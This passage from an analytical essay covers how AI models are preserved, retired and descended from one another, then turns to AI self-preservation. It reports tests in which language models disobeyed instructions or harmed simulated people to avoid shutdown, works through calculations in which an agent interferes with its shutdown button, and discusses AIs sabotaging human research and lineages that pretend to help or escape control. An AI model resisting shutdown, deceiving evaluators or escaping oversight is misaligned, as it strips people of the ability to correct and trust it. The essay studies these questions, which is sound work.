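Without an archive, the system barely improved. Each bad edit carried over into later agents, and there was no earlier agent to go back to. Some of the gap between this version and the full system may reflect spending, since a full run cost about $22,000 and a run without the archive about $10,000. Always building on the best agent also did worse than the full system. In the full run on SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that always chose the top scorer would probably have ignored them.

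Zhang and colleagues compare their archive to the way biological evolution preserves genetic diversity. But an archived agent can still have another child, unlike an animal that died a hundred generations ago. The archive is more like a seed bank from which someone keeps planting old varieties. The rule for choosing parents gives every agent without a perfect score some chance of another child, so the agent's reproductive value stays above zero as long as the search continues.

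The agents can edit their own code, but not the archive that keeps their ancestors or the rule for choosing parents, which Zhang and colleagues fixed in advance. Later systems such as Hyperagents also let agents edit the procedure that produces the improvements, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). An agent that could also edit the archive's rules would keep its ancestors only if it left those rules in place.

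Zhang and colleagues also keep the archive for safety, because it lets people trace each change and return to an earlier version. Storing a folder of code costs almost nothing, while testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. But running an agent as it was also requires its original language model, and Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025. Someone could connect the stored code to another model, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested their best agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since retired too. In that test, the agent solved 59.5 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent.

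### Valuing an ancestor by its descendants

An agent that is good at programming doesn't necessarily have good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose each parent with the best result that any of that parent's descendants later achieved. The correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

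The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. A clade's score is the share its members passed of all the tests they took. Suppose every agent takes 60 tests. One agent passes 30, but its two children pass only 20 each, so its clade has passed 70 of 180, or 39 per cent. Another agent passes only 24, but its two children pass 33 each, so its clade has passed 90 of 180, or 50 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second agent as a parent, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first because its own score is higher.

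Clade scores predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, even after Wang and colleagues removed the test results most closely tied to that descendant. These correlations give more weight to agents that were tested more. When all agents count equally, the advantage on SWE-bench is smaller (0.51 compared with 0.41).

The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent and used 800 tests each. The first found an agent that solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the second found one that solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in processor time, using 517 hours compared with 1,231, although some of that difference came from running edits and tests in parallel. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes another system that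 scores agents by their descendants, since some changes help later generations without improving an agent's own results right away.

Like Harris's lineage exponent, a clade score credits an ancestor with what its descendants achieve. It measures the ancestor's value as a source of further agents, and this value depends on how much of the search is left. As its budget runs out, the Huxley-Gödel Machine concentrates on the clades with the best results, then returns a single agent. An ancestor that started a successful line may then have no further use, like an animal that has finished breeding and has no young to care for.

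Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve stores programs that solve mathematical or engineering problems, rather than agents that edit themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model alters some of the better programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Its database lets the system return to good programs it found earlier, but doesn't keep all of them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high rankings enter it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a related system that deletes some programs when its database is full.

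A database that kept only the top scorers could fill up with near-identical programs, so AlphaEvolve uses techniques that preserve variety, such as dividing the population into separate islands. Another technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. A short program can then stay in the database even if many longer ones score higher. As with the two types of *E. coli* that shared a flask, this protects only the niche, and a better short program will replace the current one.

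### Family trees of open models

Outside these experiments, people create descendants of AI models by altering models that others have published. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Many entries list a parent model. A child may be a fine-tune (a copy trained further), a compressed copy, an adapter or a merger of several models.

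Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's original, but only two of those had descendants of their own. Uploading a new model doesn't remove the one it was derived from, so the older model can remain available alongside its successors.

Laufer and colleagues measured what models inherit from their parents by comparing the models' descriptions, including their licence, supported languages, task and documentation, rather than their weights. Fine-tuned models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, but siblings usually resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

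Random mutation would normally make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If each child changed a random 20 per cent of its parent's traits, it would share 80 per cent with the parent, but two siblings would share only about 64 per cent (0.8²). If every child changed the same 20 per cent in the same way, siblings would share all their traits but still differ from the parent. Models on Hugging Face resemble their siblings more than their parents, which suggests that people who adapt a model tend to change similar things.

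Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases in which a child model could have inherited its parent's licence, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original agreement, but when a child's licence differed from Gemma's, it was most often one of two that contain no such rule. A developer's conditions can therefore disappear in one generation even when the model's weights are passed on with only small changes.

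Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong trend towards English alone. Their documentation was about half as long on average, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had documentation containing phrases such as "automatically generated". This weakens the comparison with genes. If two people use the same fine-tuning software, it may generate nearly identical documentation for their models, which makes the siblings look similar regardless of their weights. A model whose page mentions only English may still be able to write French.

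### Traits that pass through training data

A model can acquire another model's traits without inheriting its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one language model, the teacher, produced training data for another, the student. The researchers told the teacher to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". After training on the teacher's numbers, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal or answered in the style of a cat lover.

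Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they called subliminal learning, reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. Another group found it in a version of Google's Gemma. A developer who searched the training data for unwanted opinions would find only numbers, and so could pass on a trait without knowing it. This affects the calculation of relatedness, because a successor might share a disposition with an older model even if its developers had tried to exclude it.

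The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so the paper studied open models. Even if the effect is general, this experiment doesn't show that retired models influence later ones in this way. The student learned directly from one teacher's output, while text from a retired model would usually be a much smaller part of a new model's training data.

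### How companies retire models

Companies can also preserve old models deliberately. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models and of future unreleased models that it uses extensively in its own work. It also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, though it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for such users.

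Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model, researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones, and a model that faces replacement may misbehave to avoid it. The fourth reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that a model might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 but kept it available to paying subscribers and to programmers who asked for access. The company chose Opus 3 for this partly because it was interesting to study and because many users and employees loved it. In its retirement interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. The company reviews the essays but doesn't edit them. Opus 3 also wrote in the interview that it was at peace with retirement but hoped its "spark"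 would endure in future models. That hope concerns the traits future models inherit rather than its own continued operation. Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. It retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. It plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Each retirement date is 12 to 15 months after the date in the model's version name. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice and recommends a replacement, so for customers each model has a successor, whether or not that successor inherited anything from it.

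*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that retiring models that are averse to it is disrespectful to them. It reports that many older Claude models expressed strong aversion to retirement, while newer ones expressed much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, in ways that may harm them. But Anthropic says it partly deals with shutdown avoidance by training models to view retirement more positively, which could explain the difference without any such harm. Either way, the newest models appear more willing to accept replacement. Shulman expected competition to produce this trait in emulations, but developers may have trained it into Claude models on purpose.

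OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT longer than it had first planned because users objected to its removal. The company removed the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

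The Decoder also reports that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Hendrycks predicted that AI systems could spread by being hard to remove, and GPT-4o shows how a model can be hard to remove without doing anything to prevent its removal. However, the protests kept it in ChatGPT for only about six more months. Even 0.1 per cent of users would be 500,000 people if a product had 500 million, but they couldn't keep the model running themselves because OpenAI had the weights.

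GPT-4o remained available through the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 also remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. A company that has tested its software with one model would have to test it again with another, whereas a ChatGPT user can switch models with a click.

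Programmers don't keep access indefinitely either. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which collected dates from the companies' pages on 13 November, lists retirement dates of 14 January 2027 for the last versions of GPT-4o and 1 April 2027 for GPT-5.1. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026. Software that requested the old models by name would still work, but the newer models would produce the answers.

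### Why some old versions last

The four senses of preservation give different answers for these cases:

| Earlier form | Stored information | Running agent | Inherited traits | Living descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the Darwin or Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its code | Only during tests and edits | Code that its children keep | If it has working children |
| Program in AlphaEvolve's database | Its code, unless better programs displace it | Only during tests | Code that altered copies keep | If altered copies enter the database |
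| Base model on Hugging Face | Its weights | Wherever someone runs it | Altered weights, often with a new licence | Sometimes hundreds |
| Claude Opus 3 | Its weights | For subscribers and approved programmers | Possible through data or methods | Depends on what counts as the replicator |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its weights | Not on Anthropic's own platforms | Possible through data or methods | Depends on what counts as the replicator |
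| GPT-4o | Its weights, at least while the API offers it | For programmers, until January 2027 on current plans | Possible through data or methods | Depends on what counts as the replicator |

Selection explains which archived agents have many descendants, but not why the archive exists. Researchers created it because they expected a search to find better agents if it could return to ancestors, and their results supported this. If other developers copy the method for the same reason, selection among search methods will favour keeping ancestors. The benefit resembles that of a grandmother whose help produces more grandchildren, and it lasts only as long as the search. The surviving lineages in the arithmetic market had no such protection, because that system stored no old prompts to return to when a line died out.

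Prudence explains Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every released Claude model better than selection by performance or popularity, which can't explain why the promise includes models that few people would still choose. Deleting weights is irreversible and storing them is cheap, so Anthropic can keep them in case researchers, users or the models themselves turn out to need them. Concern for the models may also have played a part, but it is hard to separate from prudence because both are reasons to keep the weights.

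Users' attachment to particular models is consistent with the decisions about which ones to keep running. GPT-4o and Opus 3 both had devoted users, while Anthropic ended access to Opus 4 on its own platforms. Commercial interest probably mattered too, because both companies limited continued access in their chat products to paying customers. OpenAI also treated declining use as a reason to withdraw GPT-4o, which it would not have done if it had acted purely out of concern for the model.

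The newsletter is the clearest case of concern for a model, because Anthropic created it in response to a preference Opus 3 expressed rather than a request from customers. It may also be good publicity. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* is more sceptical of the project. Anthropic describes its motives as precautionary and prudential, and commits to acting on models' preferences only in some cases, mainly when this takes few resources.

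Few of these arrangements would outlast the people who maintain them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that Anthropic's promise to keep weights makes the models' survival depend on the company's. He suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to release.

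## Self-preservation that comes from planning rather than selection

So far, old models have lasted because people kept them. An AI system might also act to keep itself running, either because its ancestors left more copies by avoiding destruction or because it works out that it has to exist to reach its goal.

Selection and planning can each explain self-preservation without the other. Bacteria that swim away from poison don't plan, but they leave more descendants than bacteria that stay where they are. A robot built from scratch has no ancestors and may never be copied, but it could still work out that it can't finish its task if someone switches it off.

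The two drives also differ once survival stops being useful. A man with no children and no unfinished business will still jump out of the way of a bus, because he inherited the reflex from ancestors it helped survive. A robot whose only goal is to deliver one parcel has no reason to avoid shutdown after the delivery.

### Whether intelligence brings a will to survive

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun argue that AI will lack a survival instinct because it did not evolve. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so the goal must come from elsewhere. Natural selection gave animals instincts to survive and reproduce, but AI systems never went through it, and Zador and LeCun conclude that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

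Zador and LeCun think people expect otherwise because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. But intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Their *Scientific American* article gives the example of Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals. The females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Males and females are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference.

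The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal seek dominance. They are weaker evidence about the drive to survive, since peaceful elephants avoid death too. The argument also rules out only one source of that drive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already described another. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

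Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is off, so if it can foresee the effects of its actions, it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will also try to gather resources and copy itself onto other machines. The robot values survival only as a means of playing chess, so it doesn't need to fear death or enjoy being alive.

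Omohundro adds that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting. A system that examines its own design could also deal with weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. A planner might therefore resist shutdown the first time it learned that shutdown was possible, even if no earlier version had faced the threat.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same means, such as survival and resources. Boudry objects in Quillette that it rests on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". A chess program, for example, can plan very well without taking its power supply into account. To resist shutdown, it would have to represent itself as part of the world and have goals that extend to games it hasn't started. Omohundro's argument doesn't show that these features come with intelligence.

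Boudry's comparison with domestication doesn't answer Omohundro's argument either. People could control every step of an AI's reproduction and still produce one that resisted shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its work. Boudry and Friederich say that instrumental convergence is outside the scope of their paper.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals. Survival might help a robot to fetch coffee but conflict with its goal of respecting its owner's wishes. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know how much weight it gives each goal.

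Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to stop people from pressing it. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down. There is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can reduce that chance to 10 per cent by interfering. Interfering gives it an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 units, and leaving the button alone gives it 7, so it interferes. If it expected 12 units from shutting down instead of 4, it would press the button itself.

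Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares this with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when its owner asks. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running in general but to stop on request.

### Keeping a goal without keeping the agent

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. A faster learning method could help a system for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that changed its goals could harm everything it now cares about. An agent that loves books, for example, would not want to become one that burns them. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving systems to study themselves carefully and protect their goals.

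He allows for three unusual exceptions. A system's goal might be to have a different goal, or the goal might take up so much memory that deleting part of it is worthwhile. The third exception, which he credits to Shulman, is that an agent might give itself a desire to take revenge, even at great harm to itself, and reveal this desire to deter attacks.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent will protect its goals. In one example, an AI that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that any outcome satisfies perfectly. The change looks ideal if the AI judges it by the goal it would have afterwards, but very bad if it judges by its present goal, because it would no longer have a reason to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify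 is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals.

Many AI systems don't meet these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some standard methods of learning from rewards produce agents that don't evaluate future scenarios, or don't predict how a modification would affect their later behaviour. Even a planner that meets the conditions can make mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that if an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, but that limited knowledge of the world doesn't have this effect.

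Preserving a goal doesn't require preserving the agent that has it. If two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. The goal would continue as an inherited or shared trait. A planner may therefore accept replacement for the same reason it would resist an ordinary shutdown, which is to preserve its goal.

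Whether it should do so depends on how much more capable the successor is and how likely its goals are to differ. Suppose an AI will achieve A units of its goal if it continues as it is. A successor that shares the goal would achieve G, but there is a probability p that its goals will differ, in which case the original goal gets only B. An AI that maximises its expected result should build the successor if

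(1 − p)G + pB > A,

which means that p must be less than (G − A)/(G − B). This limit varies a great deal:

| Situation | A | G | B | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successor is three times as capable, and different goals would leave nothing for the old one | 100 | 300 | 0 | 67% |
| The same successor, but different goals would cause serious damage | 100 | 300 | −1,000 | 15% |
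| The AI already achieves nearly everything it wants | 95 | 100 | 0 | 5% |

The AI's own survival isn't in the formula. If it also valued its continued operation at 250 units, carrying on alone in the first case would be worth 350. It would then refuse to let even a perfectly loyal successor replace it, because that successor would achieve only 300.

The AI may also be able to wait. In the first case, if there is a 30 per cent chance that the successor's goals will differ, building it now is worth 210 on average, which is better than never building it. But if further research would lower the risk to 3 per cent and the delay would reduce the result's value by 5 per cent, waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.97 × 300 ≈ 276.

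### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Omohundro thought it would be hopeless to try to stop intelligent systems from improving themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because improved AI would threaten them in the same way that it threatens humans.

The usual argument that advanced AI endangers people has three premises: a highly capable system can have almost any goal, many goals give a system reasons to seek power and resist shutdown, and it is hard to give a system exactly the goal its maker intended. None of these premises depends on whether the maker is human. In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the hardware that the first AI runs on, and destroys the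 first AI when it tries to intervene.

Giving the successor the same goal may not prevent conflict. If each AI wants to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, they will compete for metal, and this could happen even if they are exact copies. Salib expects many AIs to have self-centred goals like this because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions.

A successor might also learn a different goal from the same rewards, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It seems to have learned to value the keys themselves. Similarly, an AI that learned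 to value bending wire into paper clips might produce a successor that valued casting them from molten metal. The first AI would consider that a failure even if the successor made more paper clips.

Salib thinks AIs will probably recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to align the result. Most people can understand the danger of advanced AI, but only a few can improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human abilities, "at least if AIs have their way". AIs might show one another their code so that they can agree to hold back, and might sabotage human research to stop people building more capable systems.

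Readers commenting on Salib's shorter version of the argument replied that many improvements seem safe. An AI could get faster processors or add a calculator without changing its goals. It could make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task, as the owners of Shulman's emulations do. It could keep backups and return to an earlier version if something went wrong.

Salib answered that the safest improvements will probably add less to an AI's abilities, and that a successor with new goals wouldn't want to restore the old version from a backup. The second point is convincing if the successor controls the backups, but less so if the original keeps running and tests each change on a copy that can't act outside the test. Even then, a capable copy might hide its new goals.

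The calculation above suggests another reply, that an AI can recognise the danger and still decide the risk is worth taking. Competition makes this more likely. If a rival is about to build a system that will take all the resources, an AI that waits may achieve nothing, which would reduce A to zero. In the first case in the table, any chance of a successor with the right goals would then be better than waiting.

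Selection could also undermine caution, just as it could undermine Hinton's maternal instincts. If greater ability brings more resources, a few lineages of AIs that don't care what their successors want could come to dominate, even if the cautious ones judged the risk correctly. People can also improve an AI without its agreement. The coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote themselves because researchers had set them that task, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether an AI would choose to do so.

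### How to trust a more capable successor

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares building a successor to delegating work to someone much more intelligent. The original agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, but it may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down. It also can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could always predict them, the successor would be no more intelligent than the original.

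In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve successors with similar goals, which approve further successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They looked for something like mathematical proof because small risks add up over many changes. If each self-modification has an independent 1 per cent chance of ruining an agent's goals, they have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting through 100 modifications.

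But an agent that acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal has trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way. It needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general. The agent could approve a successor that relied on weaker assumptions, but then each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle in simple settings, but not a general method for agents that reason with probabilities.

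Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, consider the probabilistic case, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. They sketch a proof that an agent which chooses its response to every possible situation in a single decision never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks.

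Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because if one decision settles everything, no later version has to be trusted to think for itself. Extending the result to agents that decide as they go requires the further assumption that their separate choices are already well coordinated. None of this yet shows how a neural network could check the goals of its successor, or even its own.

### Which explanation fits language models

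Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, and Thorstad report that in recent tests, leading language models sometimes disobeyed instructions, or harmed people in simulations, to avoid shutdown or replacement. They add that clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this resistance in some cases. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) cautions that researchers designed the situations to bring out rare behaviour. The results are therefore better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

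Natural selection is the least likely explanation for these results. It would require that models left more successors because they resisted shutdown. But developers decide which models to build on, and they try to train such resistance out. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after its first retirement because users protested, not because the model resisted.

Planning is a better explanation, because a model can't finish a task after it shuts down. But a model could also resist shutdown without thinking about its own survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* suggests that training may reward models for working around obstacles, even when this means ignoring some instructions. The model would then treat shutdown as another obstacle. The effect of clearer instructions is consistent with both explanations, since a model that understands it should stop may no longer treat finishing the task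 as its goal. This effect is harder to reconcile with a strong desire to survive for its own sake.

Models may also imitate the people who wrote their training text, most of whom wanted to stay alive. That text includes stories about computers that resist being shut down, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples of an AI arguing for its own continued operation. The models then made similar arguments in new situations, pointing to unfinished work and the loss of what they had learned about their users. This shows that such examples can produce the behaviour, but not that ordinary human writing does.

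Imitation also complicates Zador and LeCun's argument. A language model didn't evolve by natural selection, but the people who wrote its training text did, so it could acquire something like their survival instinct by imitating them. That instinct would supply the motivation that Boudry thinks intelligence alone may not provide, and the model might use its planning ability to act on it. If such a model could also copy itself without human control, selection could strengthen the instinct, whatever its origin.

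## Whether an evolving AI lineage would keep its human makers

An AI system that acted to keep itself running would, for now, still need people to supply its electricity and repair its machines. Samuel Butler described a similar dependence in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published in the Christchurch *Press* on 13 June 1863. He predicted that machines would become the superior race, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. But he thought the machines would treat us kindly, because they would depend on us to feed them, repair them and produce their young, much as we depend on farm animals.

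Butler added that machines would depend completely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought they might eventually do so, because people wanted it and would help bring it about.

The comparison with farm animals supports less than Butler claimed. Farmers who depend on a species have a reason to keep it going, but not necessarily to treat each animal well. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, but many spend their lives in crowded sheds. Working horses often had better care, but their numbers fell steeply once tractors and lorries could do their work.

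Dependence on people also doesn't explain why selection would favour the machines that help them. Suppose two AI lineages use the same electricity grid, and one devotes 5 per cent of its resources to public health, which keeps the grid's engineers at work. Both lineages get reliable electricity, including the one that contributes nothing. If they are otherwise equal, the helpful lineage falls to half the size of its rival after about 14 generations, even though neither could survive without people.

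### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao examine what could give a lineage that helps people an advantage. Their model, published in November 2026, divides an AI population into units of computing power, each large enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage consists of units that share an inherited policy, such as the members of a model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, a unit either gives up something to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call an aligned action, or puts everything into producing more units, which they call a self-directed action. The model doesn't require an AI to reason about people or care about them.

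People can respond by giving extra resources to some units. They reward a helpful unit with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their rewards. Let B be the size of the reward and c the cost of helping, both as shares of what a unit earns in a normal cycle. A helpful unit can expect sB in rewards and a self-directed unit (1 − s)B. The difference is rB, where r = 2s − 1. If people's rewards are better than random, selection favours helping all the time when

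rB ≥ c.

If helping puts a unit at a 5 per cent disadvantage and people are 90 per cent accurate, r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 6.25 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, r is 0.2 and the reward must be at least 25 per cent. If people hand out rewards at random, r is zero and no reward is large enough, because self-directed units receive as much as helpful ones.

Lo and Zhao compare this condition with Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human rewards in place of relatedness. Both rules depend on whether benefits go mainly to those with the helpful trait. Hamilton's rule can favour a helper that never gets anything back, but here the helper itself receives the reward, like a shopkeeper who treats customers well so that they return.

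### Help as insurance against shared failures

Selection can favour some help for people even when it goes unrewarded in normal cycles. Units in a lineage may share weights, hardware and a power supply, so a single fault can stop them all. In Lo and Zhao's model, this happens in each cycle with probability p. After such a failure, each unit has hA successors through the lineage's own repairs, and another hH if people restore it. People restore a helpful unit with probability s and any other unit with probability 1 − s.

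If B is zero, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one whose units help in a share f of cases, where

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r.

The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises as failures become more frequent and falls as helping becomes more burdensome. The next term subtracts the effect of human mistakes, since some self-directed units receive the same protection without helping. The last term subtracts the effect of self-repair, which makes human help less valuable.

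Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles, helping carries a 5 per cent penalty and people are 90 per cent accurate. The insurance term is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and human mistakes reduce it by 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.12. Without self-repair, selection favours helping about 28 per cent of the time. If the lineage can repair itself a tenth as well as people can, the share falls to about 16 per cent, and it reaches zero at about 23 per cent of human capacity. Even without self-repair, the share is zero if people are less than about 78 per cent accurate.

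A lineage that mixes the two actions can outgrow one that always takes the same action, because gains and losses multiply over time. The table shows the sizes of three lineages after 100 cycles, two of them with failures, relative to a lineage that never helps. It uses the same figures but leaves out self-repair.

| Share of actions that help | Effect of two failures | Effect of 98 normal cycles | Final relative size |
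|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28% | 10.4 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| All | 81 | 0.007 | 0.53 |

After each failure, people restore 10 per cent of the lineage that never helps, 32 per cent of the mixed one and 90 per cent of the one that always helps. The lineage that always helps survives failures best, but it gives up so much growth in normal cycles that it ends up smallest. If 100 cycles passed without a failure, the mixed lineage would shrink to about a quarter of the size of the one that never helps. This kind of help therefore lasts only if AI systems fail fairly often.

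Lo and Zhao assume that units in the same lineage choose their actions independently, but copies of one model may behave alike. Mixing would then have no benefit, because the whole lineage would be either helpful or self-directed when a failure occurred. Selection would favour either always helping or never helping. In the example, it would favour never helping if people were 90 per cent accurate, and always helping only if they were more than about 92.5 per cent accurate.

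It is also unclear how closely real repairs would follow the model. A company whose data centre fails will normally restart its own models because they earn money, whether or not they have benefited anyone else. If profit is a poor guide to human benefit, the accuracy of restoration could be only slightly above one half. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they have no record of suitable failures to estimate p from.

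### How the arrangement can decay

An AI lineage could use its resources for its own backups instead of for helping people. In the example, suppose that a restored unit has one successor. Each 1 per cent of resources used for helping then adds an average of 0.16 successors per unit after a failure. If the same resources would add more than 0.16 when used for backups, selection favours putting all of them into backups. Help then drops to zero at once, rather than declining gradually as it does when self-repair takes no resources.

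Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without any new technology. Suppose people can repair only a fixed number of machines, and the lineage's own capacity per unit begins at 1 per cent of what people can offer. Selection then favours helping people about 27 per cent of the time. Once the population is 23 times larger, people can offer each unit only one twenty-third as much, and selection no longer favours any help. This applies to work such as replacing burnt-out chips, but less to software patches, since one patch can serve any number of copies. If the AI population can't keep growing without human repairs, failures will repeatedly reduce it, and help may return.

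People may also stop distinguishing helpful systems from the rest, because evaluating AI takes effort and people who don't contribute can still enjoy the results. The helpful AI lineage faced the same problem. If careful evaluators are 90 per cent accurate and everyone else restores systems at random, at least 69 per cent of people must be careful evaluators before selection favours any help.

In Lo and Zhao's model, careful evaluation is a heritable human trait that dies out if its benefits are entirely public, which would take many human generations. A government could start funding evaluation through taxes much sooner, and a later government could cut that funding, so the outcome would depend more on politics than on who had the most children.

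While people control which systems reproduce, they can also penalise those that don't help, but harsher penalties aren't always better. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's successors by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten, except that pretenders always pass. Genuine helpers do best only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a penalised system's successors. Self-directed systems do best under a weaker penalty, and pretenders do best under a stronger one because evaluators sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake.

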